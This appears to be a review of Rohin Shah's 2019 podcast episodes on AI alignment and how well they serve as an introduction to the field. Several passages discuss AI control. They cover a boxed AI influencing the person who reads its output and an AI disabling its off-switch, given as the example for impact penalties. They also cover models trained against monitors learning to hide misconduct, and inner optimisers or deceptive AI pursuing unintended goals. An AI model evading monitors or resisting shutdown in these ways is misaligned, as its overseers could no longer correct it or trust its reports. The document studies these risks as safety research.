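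An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026. Experiments lag behind the theory. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, most have used language models as both debaters and judges, with "some positive signs" on standard datasets. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the further problem that a debater can be honest and keep to the task, yet still reveal information in the transcript that it should not.

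Overall, Shah's worry about the resources required fits what developers have done since 2019. The theorem is a good reason to think that debate needn't require prohibitive resources, but nobody knows how many of the hard questions people care about have stable arguments.

### One agent or many services

Eric Drexler of FHI argued in a long report in early 2019 that advanced AI needn't be an agent and could instead be a set of services, an idea Shah explains in Part 2. A service is a system that does a bounded task with bounded time and computing power. AI research consists largely of such tasks, like cleaning data and trying different models. As services take over more of them, AI improves AI faster and faster, without any one system improving itself. For a bigger job, one service would break the work into pieces for other services to do.

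Drexler argued against a single, integrated, opaque system that pursues a goal over the long term. He thought such a system was unlikely to come first and clearly dangerous, so people should not build it. Services would be easier to supervise. One service could predict how much people would approve of what the others were doing, and engineers could monitor which services communicated with each other. If the service running a paperclip company began consulting the one for synthetic biology, someone could investigate. Perry asks whether the network as a whole might start optimising for something nobody chose. Shah agrees that it might, and says Drexler lists this as a research topic.

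Shah thought this was the most likely single path for AI, but he expected agents to come later because they would perform better. In speech recognition and image classification, engineers had built systems from separate modules, and then a single network trained end to end "just blew those approaches out of the water". He explained that when engineers divide a system by hand, they can't perfect the communication between its parts, and each part decides with only local information.

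According to Shah, Drexler answered that this holds for narrow tasks, but that on high-level tasks a system loses little by working with local information. Drexler's example was companies, which divide up their work. Shah replied that companies do this because human brains are small, and that an AI system with far more computing power could consider everything at once.

The way developers now build assistants mostly supports Shah. They train one network on a very wide range of material and use it for almost everything, where Drexler expected many specialised systems. But AssistanceZero is a small counterexample to the idea that end-to-end training always wins. The standard method had to learn what the person wanted and how to act at the same time, from the same noisy score, and it got nowhere. Separating prediction from action fixed this. (The separation was only partial, since all the parts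 belonged to one network, and once training was over the part that chose actions did just as well without the planner.)

Drexler's account of how work would be organised has aged better. General-purpose models now divide jobs among many copies of themselves. Research automation is also arriving piece by piece, as he expected. Shah's example in 2019 was neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good neural network designs. Developers now also use AI agents to write and test code.

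However, a team of general-purpose agents loses some of the safety Drexler wanted from services. People can still read the messages between agents, which is more than Shah thought possible inside a single network. But a model that runs the paperclip company and can also do synthetic biology doesn't have to make suspicious contact with another agent. If all the agents are copies of one model, a fault in one is probably in all of them, including any copy meant to check the rest.

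### Limits and inspection

The case for limiting AI is that avoiding disaster should be easier than doing what people want, because very few of a system's possible behaviours are exactly right, while many would not kill everyone. If developers built such limits into every system, technology could keep advancing, perhaps more slowly, until somebody solved the full problem.

One way to limit an AI is to box it, which cuts it off from the world except through chosen channels. It could still have a large effect on the world through the person who reads its output, so Shah describes a proposal to put that person in the box too. The person talks to the AI in a sealed room, and the AI can earn no more reward once the person leaves. Perry objects that the AI could plan ahead and influence what the person does afterwards. Shah answers that it would have no incentive to do so, because nothing that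 happens afterwards can affect its reward. This assumes that training produces a system that pursues only that reward. Shah's own objection is that a boxed AI would be very hard to use.

Impact measures leave the system free to act but penalise it for changing the world. In relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna worked on, the penalty depends on how many states of the world the AI puts out of reach, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Shah uses a sandwich to explain why the comparison is needed. Once he eats it, nobody can get back to a world in which it is still on his plate. If the AI were penalised for that, it would try to stop him from eating.

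Suppose Shah's sandwich can be whole or eaten and a vase can be whole or broken. That gives four states, all reachable at the start. If the AI does nothing, Shah eats his sandwich and two states remain reachable. If the AI breaks the vase, only one remains after Shah eats, so the AI is penalised for one lost state compared with doing nothing. If the comparison were with the start instead, the AI would be penalised for two lost states even if it did nothing, and it could avoid the penalty by taking Shah's sandwich away.

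Alex Turner's attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states, and requires the AI to keep its ability to achieve a range of goals roughly unchanged. In simplified form, the penalty for an action is the sum of |V_u(act) − V_u(wait)| over a set of goals u, where V_u measures how well the AI could achieve u from then on. Because the differences are absolute values, gains count as well as losses, so an AI that couldn't mine asteroids before still shouldn't be able to. Shah says this "seems kind of crazy when you first hear it", but it makes sense because money, power and survival help with almost any goal. Suppose people are about to switch the AI off. It could achieve almost nothing after waiting, but a great deal after disabling the switch. The difference is large for nearly every goal, so disabling the switch carries a very large penalty.

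Shah doubted that any such rule could prevent every catastrophe and still let people do what they wanted, because much of what they want, such as curing a common disease, has a high impact. He thought economic pressure would lead people to use systems without the limits. Turner disagreed, and Shah wanted more research on what a limited system could still do.

In standard training, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, raters instead judge answers by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Harmlessness is a kind of limit, but people judge it case by case rather than by a formula. This fits Shah's view of what developers would accept, but it is weak evidence about impact measures themselves, which could be useful even if developers don't choose them.

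Interpretability research was at an early stage in 2019 and mostly concerned image classifiers, but it could already expose mistakes. When researchers had one network generate a picture of a barbell, the picture included a muscular arm, because the training photographs always showed someone lifting the barbell. In Part 2 of the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah warns that if developers repeatedly inspect a system and fix the faults they find until they find no more, they may have selected for a system whose remaining faults are ones their tools can't detect.

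Suppose a system has 30 faults and the tools can detect 20 of them. After those 20 are repaired, an inspection finds nothing, but the 10 faults the tools can't detect remain. Shah says he would be pretty pessimistic about any system in which interpretability had turned up 10 or 20 errors. Finding no faults at the first inspection would be much more reassuring than finding none after 20 repairs.

Since 2019, researchers have extended interpretability to large language models and can trace some of the steps that lead to particular answers, but they can't yet look inside a model and rule out dangerous behaviour. Experiments with automated monitors have also found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide misconduct instead of stopping it. This supports Shah's warning. It also means that developers who want an inspection tool to remain informative have to avoid training against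 it, even when it has just revealed a fault they would like to remove.

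## Using the episodes as an introduction to the field

Near the end of Part 1 of the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry admits that so many approaches may overwhelm a listener, and asks what someone new to the field should do. Shah advises reading a lot before attempting any research. He started in September 2017 and read for about 20 hours a week over the first six months, roughly 520 hours in total, on top of the research he was already doing. The two episodes together last less than two and a half hours, so they can only be a small part of similar preparation.

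Shah also allows for a quicker route, which is to pick one problem that looks important, read everything on it, and start work. Even if the problem turns out not to matter, the intuitions gained from trying to solve it may be useful. He is wary of recommending this because people can easily pick the wrong problem, and because it's a poor way to learn about the field as a whole. But he doesn't want everyone to read widely either. He guesses that between 1% and 10% of people in the field were doing so, probably closer to 1%, and that 20% might be about right, with the rest specialising. He adds that he reads widely himself, so people who don't will probably have better criticisms of this advice.

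*Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, a list whose newest entries date from April 2020, begins with a complaint by its compiler. After years of reading about alignment, the compiler found most of the arguments familiar but of little help in deciding what to work on. Research groups explained why their own problems were worth solving, but seldom why anyone should prefer them to another group's. The complaint points to a weakness in Shah's advice, since five hundred hours of reading will teach someone to recognise the arguments but not necessarily to rank them.

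### What Shah recommended reading

Shah suggests reading for each approach. For embedded agency, he recommends Demski and Garrabrant's series. For AI services, he suggests Drexler's report, which is more than 200 pages long, or the much shorter summaries that Shah and the researcher Richard Ngo wrote. For impact measures, he names Krakovna's paper on relative reachability and Turner's post *Towards a New Impact Measure*.

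Shah recommends more papers on preference learning than on any other topic. These include papers on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' two-player game, learning from comparisons, and recursive reward modelling. He particularly likes *Inverse Reward Design*, in which the designer writes a reward function that only needs to work in the training environment. He also recommends his own series on value learning, whose first chapter covers ambitious value learning.

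Shah recommends Christiano's series for corrigibility and amplification, or just *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* for someone who wants a single post. He suggests Irving and colleagues' paper for debate.

Shah has less reading to recommend on other subjects. He has no favourite piece on boxing because he hasn't kept up with it. He knows of only one suitable post on robustness, by Christiano, and it assumes that the AI system has a very strong overseer. That post is also the closest he can suggest to an explanation of why alignment researchers should want interpretability, since the articles he recommends on interpretability explain particular techniques.

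Much of this list is blog posts, most of them on the Alignment Forum. Someone who searched only academic journals in 2019 would have missed a good deal of the field. In Part 2, Shah also suggests a spreadsheet of everything that had appeared in his newsletter, sorted by category. It was a good tool for going deeper at the time, but it is now mainly useful for older work. The last issue in the newsletter's audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is number 173, from 21 July 2022.

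### Who recommended the episodes

The Future of Life Institute describes the 2019 conversation on its page for the 2020 sequel with Buck Shlegeris and lists both parts among the works referenced.

Other people have mostly recommended Shah's later work. Nanda, in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, names Shah's "literature review and interview" among some excellent overviews of the field, but the link goes to the 2020 interview. Nanda was then an intern at DeepMind who had spent several months trying to get into alignment and had found it confusing, so he was close to the ideal listener. (He has since marked his own draft "extremely out of date".)

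The lists show much the same preference. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* includes Shah's written review of the field, his series on value learning, and a diagram of disputed hypotheses that he made with Ben Cottier, but not the 2019 episodes. Linda Linsefors's long page of links, last updated in December 2024, includes the written review and Shah's advice for alignment researchers, but also omits the episodes. The top recommendations in AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety* range from a ten-minute essay to a survey that takes about six hours, and the episodes are not among them.

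One item from Shah's reading list has been used in teaching. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from a Cambridge course, includes his summary of Drexler's report as optional reading for the first week.

None of this shows that listeners thought the episodes were bad. Shah published his written review only nine months later, and anyone compiling a list would naturally link to the newer and more thorough work.

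### Shah as a guide

Unlike a list of papers, the episodes give one person's comparison of all the approaches, including which he finds promising and where other researchers disagree with him. This is at least a start on the ranking that *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* couldn't find.

Perry's questions also help fill gaps. Near the end of Part 1 he asks whether they have left out any conception of AI, and Shah adds tool AI, meaning systems that turn inputs into outputs without pursuing any long-term goal. His example is Google Maps, which finds routes better than people do only because it has more computing power. A person with the same data and enough time could follow a similar procedure. Shah thinks such tools would be less useful than agents or services, which could come up with plans nobody had considered.

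The episodes' coverage of the field reflects one person's interests. Shah prefers corrigibility to the other aims, and he explains amplification and debate at length. When he reaches robustness in Part 2, he says he has less to say about the remaining subjects, and he covers interpretability in a few minutes. For a newcomer, the time he spends on a subject is not a reliable guide to its importance.

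Shah is open about the gaps in his knowledge, such as MIRI's work and oracles, and he often tells listeners to trust other people over him.

Shah's optimism is harder for a newcomer to judge, because he gives it only a few sentences at the end of Part 2. He says it comes less from the technical research than from his belief that people can be convinced the problem matters and persuaded to coordinate to invest more in safety. He also gives less weight than many colleagues to the idea that advanced AI will maximise some goal over the long term. He calls himself optimistic only compared with others in the field, and probably pessimistic compared with the average person.

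On 6 August 2019, in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of its own goals. He assumed that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would do nothing more about this risk. He imagined that the AI safety field had vanished, but that its existing work and the conscientious researchers elsewhere in AI remained.

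The 90% leaves out every other way AI might lead to catastrophe, so it isn't the chance that AI turns out well overall. Nor is it the chance that alignment research succeeds. It is also what Shah believed before taking other researchers' opinions into account. His first answer was "80 to 90%", and he remarked that 90% felt far too confident. At 80%, the risk of extinction is one in five, twice the risk at 90%.

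His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. AI systems would then fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would fix the underlying problems. He thought almost any route to extinction would involve AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had noticed such deception in a less serious case first. As evidence that researchers respond to problems, he pointed to the large amount of work on fairness after people discovered that AI systems could be unfair. He knew that others expected developers to patch only the visible fault and carry on.

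Shah was much more worried about a sudden jump. If AI went from below human level to far above any human within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70% or more, though he trusted this number even less. For this to be consistent with his 90% estimate, the chance of such a jump can be at most about one in seven, which would alone produce a 10% risk of extinction (0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1). A listener who thinks a sudden jump is more likely than that has good reason to be less optimistic than Shah, even if they agree with everything he says about the technical work.

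### Errors in the transcripts

The episode transcripts contain errors, some of which reverse the meaning. The worst is in Part 1, where Shah gives his opinion of amplification and debate. According to the transcript, he thinks they would probably lead to "incorrigible behavior". He must have said "corrigible", because he has just called corrigibility the right thing to aim for, and he then says "But I am worried" and lists the drawbacks.

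Other errors make a sentence baffling or hide a term that the reader might want to look up:

| Part | Transcript | Probable wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "portability" | corrigibility | What Shah finds exciting apart from amplification and debate |
| 1 | "computational deficiency" | computational efficiency | An advantage that Drexler sees in separate services |
| 1 | "true Ais" | tool AIs | Systems like Google Maps |
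| 2 | "differ to" | defer to | Shah's wish to rely on people who know more |
| 2 | "lots of theorems" | Löb's theorem | Why an agent can't easily trust a smarter successor |
| 2 | "method agency" | embedded agency | MIRI's research |
| 2 | "no free lens theorem" | no free lunch theorem | Why nobody can guarantee a helpful AI in every possible environment |
| 2 | "can be broken down" | can't be broken down | The kind of agent that Drexler argues against |

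A newcomer is unlikely to spot most of these errors, and might take "portability" for jargon where an expert would see that it is wrong. Listening is safer than reading, or readers can at least check the recording whenever a sentence seems odd. The transcript of the 2020 sequel should be easier to read, because the Future of Life Institute edited it for style and clarity.

Shah describes Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, so the player can see the million dollars before choosing. In the standard version, the million-dollar box is opaque. Leaving the extra $1,000 behind is harder to defend when the player can already see the million, so a reader who first meets the problem here may find Shah's answer stranger than they would in the standard version.

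### Newer introductions

Part 1 was already slightly old when it came out in April. Shah says in it that Drexler published his report at the beginning of "this month", and *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* dates the report to January 2019. Shah therefore seems to have recorded the conversation more than two months before its release.

The field was changing quickly. When Perry asks in Part 2 about work on inner optimisers, Shah says people have clarified that such optimisers could exist, but he isn't sure there has been much else. By August he was telling AI Impacts that if developers reached AGI within about two decades using roughly current techniques, there was about a 70% chance it would contain an inner optimiser.

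An inner optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Shah illustrates this with a training process that looks for a program to play tic-tac-toe. At first it finds programs that follow simple rules, such as taking the centre square. Eventually it may find an inner optimiser, a program that plays out every possible continuation of the game and picks the best move.

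The danger is that this inner search may optimize for a different goal from the one used in training. Nanda compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet humans pursue food, status and pleasure, and now use birth control. If training can go wrong in this way, a perfect reward function isn't enough. Nanda gives the idea more space than most others in his overview, but a listener to the 2019 episodes would barely notice it.

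Shah's follow-ups cover some of what the episodes missed. His written review, from January 2020, has more than 300 references, which he chose from about 500 articles. It is better for looking things up than for reading straight through. Its short version, which the EA Forum post *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* reproduces, gives only a sense of the topics and doesn't try to represent everyone's views accurately.

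The 2020 interview, which lasts well over two hours, is a better choice for someone who isn't yet convinced that there is a problem, because it begins with the arguments for taking the risk seriously. It also has two guests, so Shlegeris can disagree with Shah directly. Perry interviewed Shah again for the institute in 2021.

Later overviews serve different purposes. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, from November 2023, maps who is working on what, and further editions came out in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 Shah led a long Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, which covers misuse of AI by people as well as misalignment. It sets out one company's approach, so it's less suitable as a neutral survey.

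For someone who wants to do research, a course is probably more useful than any of these. Linsefors lists several, including AI Safety Fundamentals and the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which publishes its full curriculum online. A newcomer in 2026 would do better to start with a course or a recent survey and listen to the 2019 episodes once they know enough to notice what Shah leaves out.
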